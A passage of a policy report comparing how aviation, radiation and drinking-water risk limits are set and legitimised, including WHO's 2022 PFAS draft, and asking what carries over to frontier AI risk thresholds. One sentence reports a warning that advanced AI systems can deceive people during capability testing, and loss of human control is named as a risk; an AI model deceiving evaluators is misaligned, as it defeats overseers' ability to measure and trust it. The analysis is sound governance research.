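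This collective veto is hard to use. Blocking an amendment takes 97 states, and a state that doesn't respond counts towards approval. When ICAO proposed to stop requiring an acceptable level of safety performance, only 83 states replied.

An individual state can opt out more easily. Article 38 lets it depart from a standard that it considers impracticable or unsuitable, as long as it notifies ICAO of how its own rules differ. When the Council amends a standard, states that will not change their rules to match have 60 days to give notice. The Council then informs the other states, so that a foreign airline can find out which rules differ.

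Other articles limit this freedom. Article 33 requires states to recognise each other's pilot licences and airworthiness certificates only if the issuing state's requirements are at least as strict as ICAO's minimum standards. Other states may therefore turn away airlines from a state with laxer rules. Over the high seas, Article 12 applies ICAO's rules of the air, and states cannot substitute their own.

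The collision target of 5 × 10⁻⁹ did not go through this procedure because it appears in a manual, which is guidance and needs no Council vote. Officials from national aviation authorities agree on the figure in regional planning groups. A state that objected to it could not notify a difference, because the figure is not a standard. The Council did adopt a related standard in Annex 11, which requires each region to monitor how well aircraft hold their height wherever 1,000-foot separation applies.

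National law usually contains only the technical requirements derived from a risk target, not the target itself. American regulations, for example, limit the altimeter errors of aircraft that fly with 1,000-foot separation, but they don't include the collision rate used to set those limits, so a legislator who read them all wouldn't learn what rate the system is designed to tolerate.

### Radiation: from advice to statute

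ICRP's recommendations are not binding. The IAEA turns them into safety standards, which it sponsors jointly with seven other international organisations. Its Board of Governors, made up of 35 states, approves the standards. They bind the IAEA and the projects it assists, but not states in general. One of the sponsors, the International Labour Organization, includes trade unions and employers as well as governments among its decision-makers, so workers have some representation at this stage, unlike in ICRP.

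In the European Union the numbers become binding through the Euratom Treaty. The European Commission drafts basic safety standards after consulting a group of scientific experts, and the member states' ministers adopt them as a directive by qualified majority. The European Parliament gives an opinion but cannot block or amend the text. Each state must then put the directive into national law. It may not set looser limits, but it may set stricter ones, as the EU's Court of Justice confirmed in 1992.

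The OECD Nuclear Energy Agency's *Evolution of ICRP Recommendations 1977, 1990 and 2007* (2011) traces how ICRP recommendations became law in the United Kingdom. The 1977 recommendations led to a directive in 1980 and British regulations in 1985. The 1990 recommendations led to a directive in 1996 and regulations in 1999. The 2007 recommendations took ten years to reach British regulations, slightly longer than the earlier two. Each time, the British authorities had years to consult, but by then they could only choose how to apply the limits or whether to tighten them. They also added requirements that did not come from ICRP, such as radiation passbooks, which record the doses of workers who move between sites.

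Governments outside the EU have more freedom. The United States kept its older limit for workers. In 2009 its delegation to an OECD committee asked what adopting the 1990 recommendations had cost other countries. The committee commissioned a study of how the science and the rules had changed, and largely left out the monetary cost.

### Drinking-water: a choice for each state

WHO doesn't promote international standards for drinking water, because it wants each country to weigh the risks against the benefits. In the 2026 edition of its guidelines, WHO describes acceptable risk as a matter in which "society as a whole has a role to play". Each country decides whether the benefit of adopting a guideline value justifies the cost, and a country that ignores a value does not have to notify anyone.

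EU countries have given up part of their choice over drinking-water limits, because an EU directive sets maximum concentrations that national limits may not exceed. The European Parliament and national ministers adopt the directive together, so elected members of the Parliament can change the numbers. The EU's limits can differ from WHO's advice. For acrylamide, the EU limit is 0.1 µg/l, a fifth of WHO's guideline value. It corresponds to a lifetime cancer risk of 2 × 10⁻⁶, compared with 10⁻⁵ at WHO's value.

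The current directive also followed a right-to-water petition that more than 1.6 million Europeans signed, but the petition was about access and public ownership, not how much of any chemical the water may contain.

The European Parliament helps decide how much acrylamide drinking water may contain, but it only gives an opinion on how much radiation people may receive. This difference comes from the Euratom Treaty of 1957, which gave the Parliament's predecessor only an advisory role. The amount of risk does not explain it, since the nominal lifetime risk at the public dose limit for radiation is hundreds of times higher than at the acrylamide limit.

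### Who chooses the experts?

In all three fields, a small group of specialists proposes a number before any government votes on it. States and international organisations, including the associations of airlines, pilots and air traffic services, nominate the specialists on ICAO's technical panels. Governments can therefore replace their own nominees.

ICRP's Main Commission has a chair and about a dozen members, who elect their own successors and appoint the committees that do much of the detailed work. ICRP has opened committee places to applicants, but no government, trade union or patients' group has a right to a seat. Part of its money comes from the governments and industries that its recommendations affect. Anyone can comment on a draft report, but the Main Commission decides what to do with the comments. In 2011 it announced the new limit for the eye before taking account of the comments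 on its draft.

WHO's *Call for Experts* (2025) sets out the procedure for appointing an advisory group of about 12 on the long-lasting industrial chemicals known as PFAS. Members serve unpaid and as individuals, not as representatives of a government, company or campaign group. They must declare their interests and sign a confidentiality undertaking. WHO selects them "in its sole discretion", taking account of expertise, gender balance and regional balance, with particular attention to poorer countries. It does not have to explain why it rejected an applicant.

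Contractors collect and evaluate much of the evidence, and the advisory group advises on their work. *WHO Initiatives to Evaluate PFAS (Phase 1)* (Bhat, 2025) reports that the European Commission pays for part of the review. The Commission has an interest in the outcome because it proposed the EU's own PFAS limits, although a regulator's interest differs from a manufacturer's. For the wider guidelines, IVL Swedish Environmental Research Institute says in *IVL to contribute to new WHO guidelines for safe drinking water* (2026) that its researchers will help identify which substances to prioritise and which measurement methods are realistic for poorly equipped laboratories.

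Serving in a personal capacity protects experts from pressure by their governments, but it also leaves a population that dislikes their judgement with no way to replace them.

### Can expertise stand in for consent?

One argument for leaving these numbers to specialists is that few others can derive them. A parliament could not estimate the risk per sievert, and if 193 parliaments each chose a collision target, aircraft would move between incompatible systems when they crossed borders. Most radiation workers receive low doses and mid-air collisions are rare, which also suggests that the specialists have done their job well, although other causes contributed to both.

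But setting a limit also requires judging how much risk is acceptable, which expertise alone can't settle. ICRP's judgement that about 1 sievert over a career is the most that can be tolerated doesn't follow from any measurement, and WHO called its own risk level arbitrary. A radiologist knows far better than a uranium miner how likely a given dose is to cause cancer, but that gives the radiologist no special authority over how much risk the miner should take for a wage. The parents who objected to 20 mSv in Fukushima's schools were contesting a judgement about acceptable risk.

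Defenders of the system can reply that national adoption supplies the missing consent. WHO and ICRP only advise, and a number becomes binding when a government that answers to its own people adopts it. This reply is strong where the government examines the number, as Canada did when it reassessed arsenic and proposed a limit of half WHO's value. Elsewhere adoption may be a formality. *WHO’s PFAS Guidance May Increase Global Health Inequities*, by the American environmental group NRDC, argues that countries with few resources for assessing chemicals often turn WHO's guideline values directly into law. A ministry without a toxicologist can adopt a value without being able to judge whether the risk is worth accepting.

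The philosopher Allen Buchanan and the political scientist Robert Keohane proposed a test for such institutions in *The Legitimacy of Global Governance Institutions* (2006). For them, an institution is legitimate if it is morally justified in making rules and people have reason to respect those rules without first judging each on its merits. They doubt that the consent of states is enough, since many governments do not represent their people and weak states may have no real alternative. They also think it unrealistic to demand a worldwide democracy. Their own standard has several parts:

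- Democratic states continue to consent to the institution.
- It does not violate basic human rights.
- It provides benefits that people could not otherwise get, and no feasible alternative would clearly do better.
- It keeps to its own procedures and stated goals.
- It publishes enough information, and justifies its decisions well enough, for outsiders to check its conduct and press for changes.

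ICAO has a good claim to state consent, because democracies belong to it, vote in it and remain in it. It is weaker on justification, because it does not explain the original vertical target in its manual. ICRP has no member states, so it can claim the consent of democracies only indirectly, through their repeated adoption of its limits, but it explains its reasoning more fully than ICAO does for the collision target. WHO's member states consent to it as an organisation but do not vote on each guideline value.

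This test applies even to an advisory body such as WHO when governments copy its advice, because WHO then in effect makes the rule. When a government reviews the advice, the test is arguably too demanding, since the government's own legitimacy is what matters and WHO needs only to be competent and honest. The same guideline value can therefore be advice in Denmark and close to legislation in a country without the means to review it.

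### The PFAS draft of 2022

Manufacturers use PFAS in firefighting foams, non-stick coatings and many other products. In 2017, WHO started work on a guideline for PFOA and PFOS, the two PFAS that scientists have studied most. Its chemical working group discussed drafts with the authors at several meetings, and other specialists reviewed the text in 2021, according to WHO's *PFOS and PFOA in Drinking-water* (2025).

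In September 2022 WHO opened the draft to public comment, with provisional guideline values of 0.1 µg/l each for PFOA and PFOS and 0.5 µg/l for all measurable PFAS combined. *WHO Releases Draft Guidelines for PFOA and PFOS* (2022), published by ASDWA, the association of American state drinking-water officials, contrasted these values with the far lower health advisories that the US Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) had issued that June. *What Limits Will the World Health Organization Recommend for PFOA and PFOS* (Southerland and Birnbaum, 2023) made further comparisons. The table uses nanograms per litre (1,000 ng = 1 µg).

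| Authority | Value (ng/l) | Applies to |
|---|---|---|
| WHO, 2022 draft | 100 | PFOA and PFOS, each |
| WHO, 2022 draft | 500 | All measurable PFAS together |
| European Union, 2020 directive | 100, or 500 | Twenty PFAS together, or all PFAS |
| Canada, proposal | 30 | All PFAS together |
| EPA, 2023 proposal | 4 | PFOA and PFOS, each |
| Denmark | 2 | Four PFAS together |
| EPA, 2022 advisories | 0.004 and 0.02 | PFOA and PFOS respectively |

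WHO chose a concentration that waterworks with activated carbon or fine membranes could be expected to reach, rather than calculating one at which the water would be safe to drink for life. The draft described its values as "pragmatic", according to the law firm Goldberg Segalla, because the health evidence was uncertain and scientists did not agree on which effect should determine the limit.

A rough calculation shows how far this was from one existing health-based level. An adult of 60 kg who drinks 2 litres a day at the draft value takes in

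100 × 2 / 60 × 7 = 23 nanograms per kilogram of body weight a week

of either chemical. In 2020 the European Food Safety Authority had set a tolerable weekly intake of 4.4 for four PFAS together, from all sources. Water at the draft value for PFOA alone would have exceeded that about five times over.

#### Was the reasoning sound?

In a letter dated 10 November 2022, 116 scientists asked WHO to revise the draft substantially or withdraw it. The Green Science Policy Institute's *Scientists Letter* (2022) argued that the draft left out or played down evidence on cancer, liver damage, cholesterol and the immune system. The Environmental Protection Network, a group of former EPA staff, made similar points on WHO's response form (WHO, 2022).

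The two sides interpreted the same vaccine data differently. Several studies had found that children with more PFAS in their blood produced fewer antibodies after vaccination. According to the draft, diphtheria was extremely rare in the United States anyway, with fewer than one new case a year on average. The critics replied that the rarity of diphtheria was beside the point, because researchers use vaccine antibodies to gauge how well the immune system responds to infections in general.

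WHO also took the wide range of national limits as a sign that the health studies were too uncertain to use. The range does suggest that the size of the risk is poorly known, but WHO has long calculated values from uncertain evidence, such as the rat tumours behind its value for acrylamide. Uncertainty alone is therefore a weak reason not to calculate a health-based value for PFOA, which researchers have studied in exposed people as well as animals.

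The evidence on treatment was even weaker. According to the former EPA staff, the draft cited two studies for 0.1 µg/l and another two for 0.5 µg/l, but did not describe the water that the plants had treated. The scientists added in their letter that waterworks routinely remove PFOA and PFOS to levels too low to detect. Well-funded utilities may do so, but a small town may be unable to afford the equipment or keep it running.

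The scientists went too far when they rejected cost as a reason for a less protective guideline. WHO had openly accepted a higher risk for arsenic because treatment is difficult, and a poor country that spends its budget on removing PFAS may have less left for removing germs. Elizabeth Southerland, a former director in EPA's water office, made a better criticism in The New Lede's *Scientists speak out against WHO draft guidelines for PFAS in drinking water*. She said regulators commonly publish two numbers, a goal based on health and a usually less strict limit that utilities can achieve. WHO had calculated both for arsenic but offered only the second for PFAS, so governments could not see how much risk they would be accepting.

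#### The allegation of industry influence

Linda Birnbaum, a former director of the US National Institute of Environmental Health Sciences, told The New Lede that her "impression" was that people who consult largely for industry had been involved in writing the draft, but she named nobody. The former EPA staff objected that the draft favourably cited studies by employees of 3M, a PFAS manufacturer, and other privately paid researchers, while it dismissed hundreds of academic studies as too uncertain.

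These citations are a reason for concern, but they do not show that industry shaped the text. WHO's water specialists might have reached the same values because they usually consider what poorer suppliers can afford. The EU had also settled on 100 and 500 nanograms two years earlier, though for different groups of chemicals, so the numbers were not obviously out of line with other regulators' choices.

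Outsiders could not settle the question at the time because they did not know who had written the draft. WHO's practice was to name contributors in the final document, after public comment. WHO also stated on its response form that it would not post the comments. In January 2023 WHO published a list of contributors, but it was unclear whether the list was complete, according to *Former EPA and NIEHS directors urge overhaul* (2023), a press release from the institute that had organised the letter.

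By Buchanan and Keohane's standard, this secrecy was a serious failing even if every author was impartial, because it kept critics from checking whether WHO had followed its own rules on conflicts of interest.

#### WHO's response

WHO received 25 sets of comments and published replies to the most common ones. In practice, it then abandoned the draft values before they became guidelines, though it does not describe this as a withdrawal. WHO says it decided to strengthen and expand its review in light of the comments and newer evidence, and that the new effort "supersedes" the old one.

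Until there are new values, WHO advises states to keep PFAS concentrations as low as reasonably practical, prevent new contamination and stop non-essential uses. It also tells them to balance the risk from PFAS against others, including not having enough water. This advice is reasonable for a country that can work out for itself what is practical, but less helpful to a ministry that wanted a number because it could not.

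### The review that is due to give values in 2027

WHO began again in January 2024 with a four-week call for experts (WHO, 2024). It then compiled existing reviews into two databases. One has about 57,000 observations on the health effects of 66 PFAS, and the other has nearly 300,000 on the occurrence of 77 PFAS in food, water and people. WHO's report came out in July 2026 and recommended 18 PFAS and six kinds of health effect for further evaluation, according to the National Law Review's *WHO Reviews Key Ingested PFAS and Recommends 18 for Further Evaluation* (2026).

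The new process addresses several of the complaints. WHO had the method for collecting and judging the evidence published in advance, so critics can check whether the reviewers follow it. WHO also plans to consider mixtures of PFAS, since people rarely take in just one at a time.

Industry can still take part, as can anyone else. WHO's *Request for data on PFAS* (2026) gave governments, organisations and individuals until 31 July 2026 to submit evidence, and WHO was particularly interested in unpublished studies. It promises to keep confidential studies safe and to publish summaries or key studies that may inform the values. Manufacturers probably hold toxicity data that nobody else has, so excluding them could make the review worse. But if a value depended on a study available only in summary, outside scientists could not check it fully.

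The timetable looks tight, because WHO wants to establish its values in 2027 and, according to Bhat's slides, the expert groups for food and drinking-water will only start their assessments that year. If they finish on time, WHO will have its values a decade after it first took up the subject. The 2022 protest may have prevented a poor guideline, but it left countries that depend on WHO without any PFAS value for at least five years.

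Those countries had little part in the protest. None of the 116 signatories gave an address in Africa or South Asia. All but three were in Europe, North America or Australia, and the other three were in Argentina, Chile and China. The signatories worried about countries that would copy WHO's values, but they could not speak for those countries on how to divide a small budget between reducing exposure to PFAS and preventing diarrhoea. WHO's promise to seek experts from poorer countries may help, but a few individuals serving in a personal capacity cannot replace a government's own review.

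Limits set through national review can also be unstable. EPA finalized its limit of 4 nanograms per litre in 2024, and water utilities and industry challenged the rule in court. In May 2026 the agency proposed to delay compliance for PFOA and PFOS by two years, to 2031, and to rescind its limits on other PFAS, according to the Harvard Environmental and Energy Law Program's *PFAS in Drinking Water*. Judges heard the case that September. Americans can comment on such a change, sue over it or vote against the government that made it. People whose government has copied a WHO value can try to change the national rule, but they cannot vote out WHO's experts and generally cannot sue WHO, because it has legal immunity.

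The 2027 values may again reflect factors other than health. Bhat writes that the final guideline values for drinking water "will consider pragmatic aspects", but the review is also meant to propose a range of values based on health alone, which the 2022 draft lacked.

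## What carries over to frontier AI, and what does not?

No international body appears to have set a numeric risk level for frontier AI, the most capable general-purpose AI systems at a given time. At a 2024 summit in Seoul, 16 companies promised to set thresholds at which severe risks from their models would be intolerable. They could base these thresholds on model capabilities, estimated risk or other measures, and they have mostly chosen capabilities. Researchers who want something closer to a risk level have looked to older industries, above all aviation and nuclear power.

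### How writers on AI have used the older fields

Koessler, Schuett and Anderljung (2024), in *Risk thresholds for frontier AI*, drew on aviation, nuclear power, shipping and spaceflight. They defined a risk threshold as a limit on the likelihood and severity of harm. An example is a rule that a model must not raise the chance of a cyberattack of a given cost by more than a given number of percentage points. A capability threshold is a level of ability, such as giving useful instructions for a biological weapon, at which the developer must add safeguards. The three authors thought risk thresholds were better in principle but too hard to evaluate reliably. They advised companies to use risk thresholds to help set capability thresholds, and then to rely mainly on the capability thresholds.

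*A Frontier AI Risk Management Framework* (Campos, Papadatos and colleagues, 2025) proposes that developers start from an explicit risk tolerance, such as at most a 10% chance per year that a language model enables someone to damage critical infrastructure. The developer would use this tolerance to set the test scores that trigger safeguards and how well the safeguards must perform. If it could not make the safeguards good enough, it would have to stop development.

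*Establishing AI Risk Thresholds*, a report by Behrens and Özcan for the International Center for Future Generations, compares AI with nuclear power, food, medicines and aviation. In those four sectors, government agencies commonly define the acceptable risk, and companies have to show that they meet it. AI developers set their own thresholds, and in October 2024 none of the published frameworks had a numeric threshold for likelihood and severity.

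The OECD and the British government's AI Security Institute raised the comparison with people from the nuclear and aviation industries at a summit in France in February 2025. According to the OECD's *Risk thresholds for frontier AI*, participants objected that frontier systems are new, keep changing, have little record of past incidents and can serve almost any purpose. Others replied that the nuclear industry was also new when it began to discuss thresholds. That answers the objection that AI is new, but not the objection that it can serve almost any purpose, since a reactor does one job in one place.

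### One in a billion of what?

Most of these works quote the same aviation figure, one in a billion per flight hour. This is the limit for a single failure condition, such as the loss of all flight controls, but it is easy to misread as the limit for all catastrophic accidents. Campos and colleagues, for example, write that the FAA limits catastrophic accidents to fewer than one per billion flight hours, or one in 114,155 years of continuous flight by a single aircraft.

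FAA's *System Design and Analysis* (2024) traces the number to the certification of Concorde, when British regulators divided the allowance for all system failures among an assumed 100 such conditions. The European counterpart, *AMJ25.1309 Change15*, says the figure of about 100 is assumed "arbitrarily".

The whole allowance equals one accident in about 1,140 aircraft-years, a hundred times the rate in Campos and colleagues' version. Even this rate excludes accidents with other causes. The FAA also says its values "do not represent FAA accident-rate goals or expectations".

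*Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* (Ziosi, Plueckebaum and colleagues, 2026) and Koessler and colleagues both keep the original words "failure conditions", but neither explains that the limit applies to each condition separately. Behrens and Özcan apply the limit to "critical system failures" in general.

Engineers can divide a risk allowance among possible failures only if they can list those failures. The FAA expects manufacturers to examine each of an aircraft's functions and classify what would happen if it failed. Nobody has a comparable list for a frontier AI system, which can attempt almost any task involving text or code.

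### What the three fields had to work with

| Condition | In the three fields | Frontier AI in 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| A defined harm | A collision, a case of cancer | Broad categories such as biological weapons and cyberattacks, mostly described in words |
| A unit of exposure | A flight hour, a year's dose, 70 years of drinking the water | None agreed |
| Data or a dose-response curve | Radar tracks, bomb survivors, tumours in rats | Test scores, some studies with human participants and expert judgement |
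| A measurable stand-in for risk | Altimeter error, dose, concentration | Capability tests and tests of safeguards |
| Many separate small events | Height deviations | Many for cybercrime, few or none for a system that escapes human control |
| A body able to revise the number | ICAO, ICRP, WHO | Developers, each for its own thresholds |

The harm is still loosely defined. *Open Problems in AI Risk Modeling* (2026), a workshop paper from September, finds that thresholds remain largely qualitative or based on capabilities. One example it gives is "meaningful uplift", which means significant extra help towards making a biological weapon. Two assessors could disagree about whether a model had reached that threshold. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) gave one developer 7% for how it set a risk tolerance. That developer had written that its most dangerous models would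 let a non-expert reliably produce and use a weapon of mass destruction. A reader can't tell from this whether the company would accept a one-in-a-hundred or a one-in-a-million chance of such an attack.

Choosing a unit of exposure for frontier AI is hard. Koessler and colleagues suggest counting harm over 12 months, but note that building a biological weapon may take several years, so an attack that began with this year's model might not be counted. A limit for each model would have the same weakness as the collision target, because the total permitted harm would double if the number of models doubled.

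The developer also has to decide how many dangers share one limit. American regulators once allowed a rocket launch a risk of 30 in a million from each of three causes: debris, toxic gas and blast. They later replaced these with a single limit of 100 in a million for all three, which left the total about the same. A developer with separate thresholds for cyberattacks, biological weapons and loss of control would need to add them up in the same way, which it can't do while they are expressed in words instead of numbers.

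Many developers estimate marginal risk, the amount that a new model adds to the existing risk. *Toward Risk Thresholds for AI-Enabled Cyber Threats* (2026) finds that most frameworks use existing AI systems as the baseline, rather than what people could do without AI. If each new model adds 10% to the risk left by the one before, and every developer regards 10% as small, the risk more than doubles after eight models without anyone exceeding a threshold. ICRP's dose limit prevents such drift in radiation protection because it caps a person's total exposure from all regulated sources.

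Developers can revise their thresholds quickly, but they profit from taking the risks they are judging. Koessler et al. and Campos et al. think regulators should ultimately decide how much risk is acceptable. The Global Call for AI Red Lines campaign has asked for clear and verifiable thresholds with international backing, but an international body would be slow. Europe took almost seven years to make ICRP's new eye dose limit binding, and a threshold written for one generation of AI models could be obsolete in much less time.

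### Can a capability test do the work of a dose?

Instruments can measure a dose, and scientists have estimated how much harm each additional unit does. Developers can also measure a model's capabilities to some extent. For example, they can give a model a set of hacking tasks, count how many it completes and repeat the test on the next model. But there is no agreed figure for how much harm follows from each additional task completed.

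The missing figure depends on things outside the model. Suppose, as an invented example, that a developer tolerates a 1% chance a year that its model enables a serious attack on infrastructure. Experts estimate that 20 groups would try, and that the model's unrestricted help would give each of them an extra 5% chance of success:

20 × 0.05 = 1 additional attack a year

To bring this down to 0.01, safeguards have to stop 99% of the attempts that would have succeeded. If a more capable model raises the 5% to 10%, the safeguards have to stop 99.5%. This is what Campos and colleagues mean when they say that the tolerance and the test score together determine how good the safeguards must be. Engineers use the same calculation to work out how many viruses a waterworks has to remove.

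The capability test helps estimate only the 5%. If 200 groups would try instead of 20, the safeguards would have to stop 99.9% of attempts, and testing the model can't show how many groups would try. Governments may have intelligence about such groups, while companies know what their models can do, so neither can do the whole calculation alone. The 5% is also ambiguous unless the developer specifies who is using the model. *Toward Risk Thresholds for AI-Enabled Cyber Threats* objects that industry thresholds often leave open whether the attacker is a novice or an expert.

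The example also assumes that each group has to defeat the safeguards separately. If one group publishes a way around them, all 20 groups may get through. Reich's collision model has a similar weakness. It treats the errors of two aircraft as independent, but a single mistake by a controller can misdirect both.

Campos and colleagues propose asking experts for the missing figure. For example, a panel would decide which tasks a model must be able to do before it adds ten percentage points to a criminal group's chance of getting malicious software into one of America's largest companies. A test score would then indicate a level of risk, which it does not do now. But the slope would rest on expert opinion, whereas ICRP's rests on cancers counted among people whose radiation doses physicists had reconstructed.

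Measurement is a further difficulty. Behrens and Özcan warn that advanced AI systems can deceive people when their capabilities are tested, a problem that doesn't arise when a badge records radiation.

Turbidity, the cloudiness that waterworks monitor after their filters, may be a better comparison than dose. Operators act on a high reading, but they can't tell from it how many people will fall ill. Engineers know what the reading means because they have tested how well filters remove germs at different levels of cloudiness. The nearest equivalent of these tests for AI is a study in which some people attempt a task with a model's help and others without it. Participants at the OECD meeting considered studies with people crucial. A capability threshold backed by such studies would deserve much more trust than one without them.

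### Can incident reports do the work of height deviations?

Monitoring agencies learn about collision risk from aircraft that fly at the wrong height without hitting anything. This works because a harmless deviation and a fatal one can start in the same way. Whether another aircraft is there depends on chance, and the agencies can calculate the probability from traffic data.

Small AI incidents would be equally informative about large ones if the two differed mainly by chance. If criminals use a model to send a million fraudulent messages, the number of victims probably varies in a fairly regular way, so small cases help in estimating the risk of large ones. It is less clear that thefts of customer records help in estimating the risk of an attack that shuts down a power grid, because such an attack needs different skills and a different motive. Nobody knows which minor incidents, if any,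 would be early stages of a system escaping human control.

The European Union already requires providers of the largest general-purpose models to track, document and report serious incidents, but reports alone are not enough to estimate risk. Aviation combines its reports with three other things: a fixed definition (300 feet), so that agencies count the same events; flight hours to divide by; and scrutiny groups, whose members decide how long each aircraft was actually exposed to danger. An AI counterpart would need data on how much people use each model and for what, and this information is mostly private at present.

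Under-reporting would probably be worse in frontier AI than in aviation. When an aircraft crosses from Chinese to South Korean airspace at the wrong height, two control centres can see it and check each other's reports. A developer may be the only one to see what its model did on its own computers.

Old incident reports also lose their value faster in AI than in aviation. China RMA still estimates height-keeping from radar recordings made in 2008, which is tolerable because rules for altimeters change slowly. An AI incident from two years ago may involve a model that few people still use and whose abilities and safeguards differ from those of its successors. Incident reports could therefore support a rough, frequently revised risk estimate for common harms such as fraud, but using them to estimate the risk of a catastrophe would also require a tested account of how small incidents lead to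 one.

### What ten quiet years would prove

Without such an account, the only direct evidence is the absence of catastrophes. By the rule that gave 600 million flight hours for collisions, ten years without an AI catastrophe, however one defines it, would show with 95% confidence only that its rate is below about

3 / 10 = 0.3 a year

The record would therefore be consistent with a catastrophe rate of up to about 30% a year, or roughly one every three years. Lowering that bound to one in a million a year would take three million years without a catastrophe.

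Counting in model-years instead of calendar years doesn't lower the bound on total risk. If 50 models were in use throughout the decade, the record would cover 500 model-years, and the bound would fall to 0.6% per model-year. But with 50 models running at once, the bound for all of them together would still be 30% a year. The rate per flight hour matters to an airline passenger because a collision elsewhere leaves that passenger unharmed. A worldwide catastrophe would affect people everywhere, whichever model caused it, so the relevant figure is the total risk from all models.

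Even 30% is too optimistic, because the formula assumes a constant rate. Ten years without a catastrophe from weaker models provide little evidence about the risk in the first year with a much stronger one. If the catastrophe would leave no survivors, the record may be even less informative, since nobody would be alive to observe any other record.

None of this is evidence that the risk is high. The same ten years would be just as consistent with a rate of zero.

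### 400,000 deaths a year, within the limit

Even with a reliable estimate, a regulator would still need a level to compare it with, and borrowing one from the three fields gives strange results. At ICRP's coefficient of 5% per sievert, the public limit of 1 mSv carries a risk of about 5 × 10⁻⁵ for each year of exposure. Suppose a government read this as the yearly risk of death that AI may impose on any one person. ICRP does not use the limit this way, and the harm from radiation would come decades later, but this example uses only the size of the number.

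If the only danger were a catastrophe that killed everyone, each person's risk would be the same as the chance of the catastrophe. The government would therefore permit a chance of one in 20,000 every year. For a world population of about 8 billion, that comes to

8,000,000,000 × 0.00005 = 400,000 expected deaths a year

"Expected" means an average over possible outcomes. Almost every year would pass without a death, but about once in 20,000 years everybody would die. The rule would permit disasters that killed a million people at random every two and a half years, since these would also average 400,000 deaths a year.

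A stricter limit on individual risk lowers the number of expected deaths but does not remove the difficulty. Koessler and colleagues report that many regulators use one in a million a year, which would allow 8,000 expected deaths a year worldwide. WHO's cancer risk level of 10⁻⁵ over 70 years would allow about 1,100 a year. Either figure might seem tolerable for a technology with large benefits if the deaths were separate accidents. Most people would judge a yearly chance of everyone dying differently, even if the expected deaths were the same, because that outcome would also end every family and culture and prevent future generations.

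Some regulators have separate criteria for societal risk. Koessler and colleagues cite a survey in which the acceptable frequency of an accident that kills 1,000 people ranged from one in a million to one in 100 billion a year. One can stretch the most lenient of these to 8 billion deaths by keeping the expected number of deaths the same:

10⁻⁶ × 1,000 / 8,000,000,000 = 1.25 × 10⁻¹³ a year

This is once in 8 trillion years, 400 million times stricter than the level taken from ICRP's limit. Nobody wrote the criteria for tunnels and dangerous cargo with all of humanity in mind, and no analysis could show that a real technology meets such a number. Still, the gap is far larger than disagreement over the risk per sievert could explain. A government that copied a number from another field would in effect be deciding how to value a mass catastrophe without discussing it.

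Koessler and colleagues suggest that regulators may have to derive a risk level for AI by weighing its harms against its benefits, because no other industry may have comparable harms and benefits. Shipping regulators tried something similar when they used aviation data to estimate how much benefit justifies one death, measuring benefit by company revenue. For AI, revenue would leave out much of the benefit, such as scientific discoveries that anyone can use. Ziosi and colleagues add that cost-benefit analysis works poorly when uncertainty is high and the harms are hard to quantify.

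### Nobody verified the older numbers either

Supporters of a numeric level for AI have a good reply to much of this, which is that regulators can use a number without verifying it directly. Nobody has directly verified any of the three older numbers, because the tests would take far too many years or people. Regulators adopted them anyway and used them to set specifications for altimeters, plan shielding and compare water treatment methods.

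This is enough to answer the demand for direct proof. It doesn't show that a number for AI would be equally useful, because observations fixed at least one end of the calculation in each of the older fields. Monitoring agencies start from real height errors, ICRP starts from cancers among bomb survivors, and WHO based its figure for acrylamide on tumours in rats. Estimates of the risk of an AI catastrophe have no observed starting point. Two careful teams could probably produce estimates that differ by a factor of a thousand, and nothing they could measure would show which was closer.

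Breaking the catastrophe into steps is of limited help in estimating its probability. Koessler and colleagues suggest asking a separate assessor about each stage of a biological attack: forming the idea, acquiring the agent, growing it, preparing it for use and releasing it. This makes it harder for a company to steer the result, but errors in the same direction multiply. If each of the five assessors estimates half the true probability, the combined estimate is too low by a factor of 32.

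The consequences of a wrong estimate also differ. When ICRP found that it had badly underestimated the risk of fatal cancer from radiation, it could still lower the dose limit for workers, and most of those at risk never got cancer from their work. A mistaken estimate of the risk of an AI catastrophe might be discovered only when the catastrophe happened.

The reply is therefore much stronger for some AI risks than for others. Cybercrime incidents are recorded, cause measurable losses and recur often enough for regulators to correct a bad estimate, so a number could become useful there within a few years. For loss of control, a number would for now mostly reflect how much risk the people setting it were willing to take. It can still be worth publishing, since companies already make such judgements without stating them whenever they release a model. But participants at the OECD meeting raised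 the danger that readers will mistake a value judgement for a measurement because it is expressed as a precise number.

### What may transfer without a reliable probability

Regulators in the older fields do not always require a probability estimate. The FAA exempts escape equipment and emergency lighting from its usual probability analysis because too many circumstances can lead to an evacuation. It instead asks for specific design features or for tests showing that the equipment works. It also expects manufacturers to design aircraft so that no single failure, however improbable, leads to a catastrophe.

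A developer could follow that last rule without estimating any probabilities. If only a filter on a model's answers stops the model from helping someone build a weapon, the design breaks the rule, and the developer has to add another barrier, such as giving the relevant abilities only to customers it has checked. The rule protects less when the barriers can fail together. Two filters trained on the same examples may miss the same request, just as two altimeters can share a fault, so someone has to look for common causes of failure.

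#### Safety plans

The water safety plan is probably the easiest feature from the earlier sections to adapt to frontier AI. A supplier lists its hazards and gives each one a control, a measurement, a limit and a correction. Campos and colleagues' framework has almost the same form, requiring a safeguard to reach a set standard when a test score passes a set value. But AI developers often lack the correction. A waterworks can divert cloudy water before it reaches anyone, and a company that runs a model on its own computers can likewise restrict or withdraw it. A company that publishes a model for anyone to download can't withdraw it, so the model needs to meet a higher standard before release.

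At waterworks, good audit scores generally did not go with good results. An AI developer could similarly have an excellent document and poor safeguards, so an auditor would have to attack the safeguards as well as read about them.

#### A duty to go below the threshold

Capability thresholds give a developer no reason to do more for a model that falls just short of them. ICRP's duty of optimisation would correct this weakness. British regulators similarly require a company to keep reducing risk until the cost of doing more is "grossly disproportionate" to the benefit. A developer that cannot estimate the probability of harm can still compare safeguards, for instance by how many harmful requests each one stops per dollar. Under such a rule, it would have to adopt the cheap and effective ones.

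An AI company with a duty to reduce risk as far as is reasonable could not tell when it had done enough. The plant in the valve example could, because it had a money value for each unit of dose, derived from a risk coefficient. Even with such a value, American nuclear companies complained that the duty was vague. AI companies would have more reason to complain, and competition would push them to do less wherever the duty was unclear. The duty would work best for measures that are plainly cheap.

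European transport regulators have a simpler rule, which requires a new system to be at least as safe overall as existing ones. A similar rule for AI would need a fixed baseline, such as the risk in a stated year. Otherwise the accepted level of risk could gradually rise, as it can now under marginal risk assessments.

#### Provisional values

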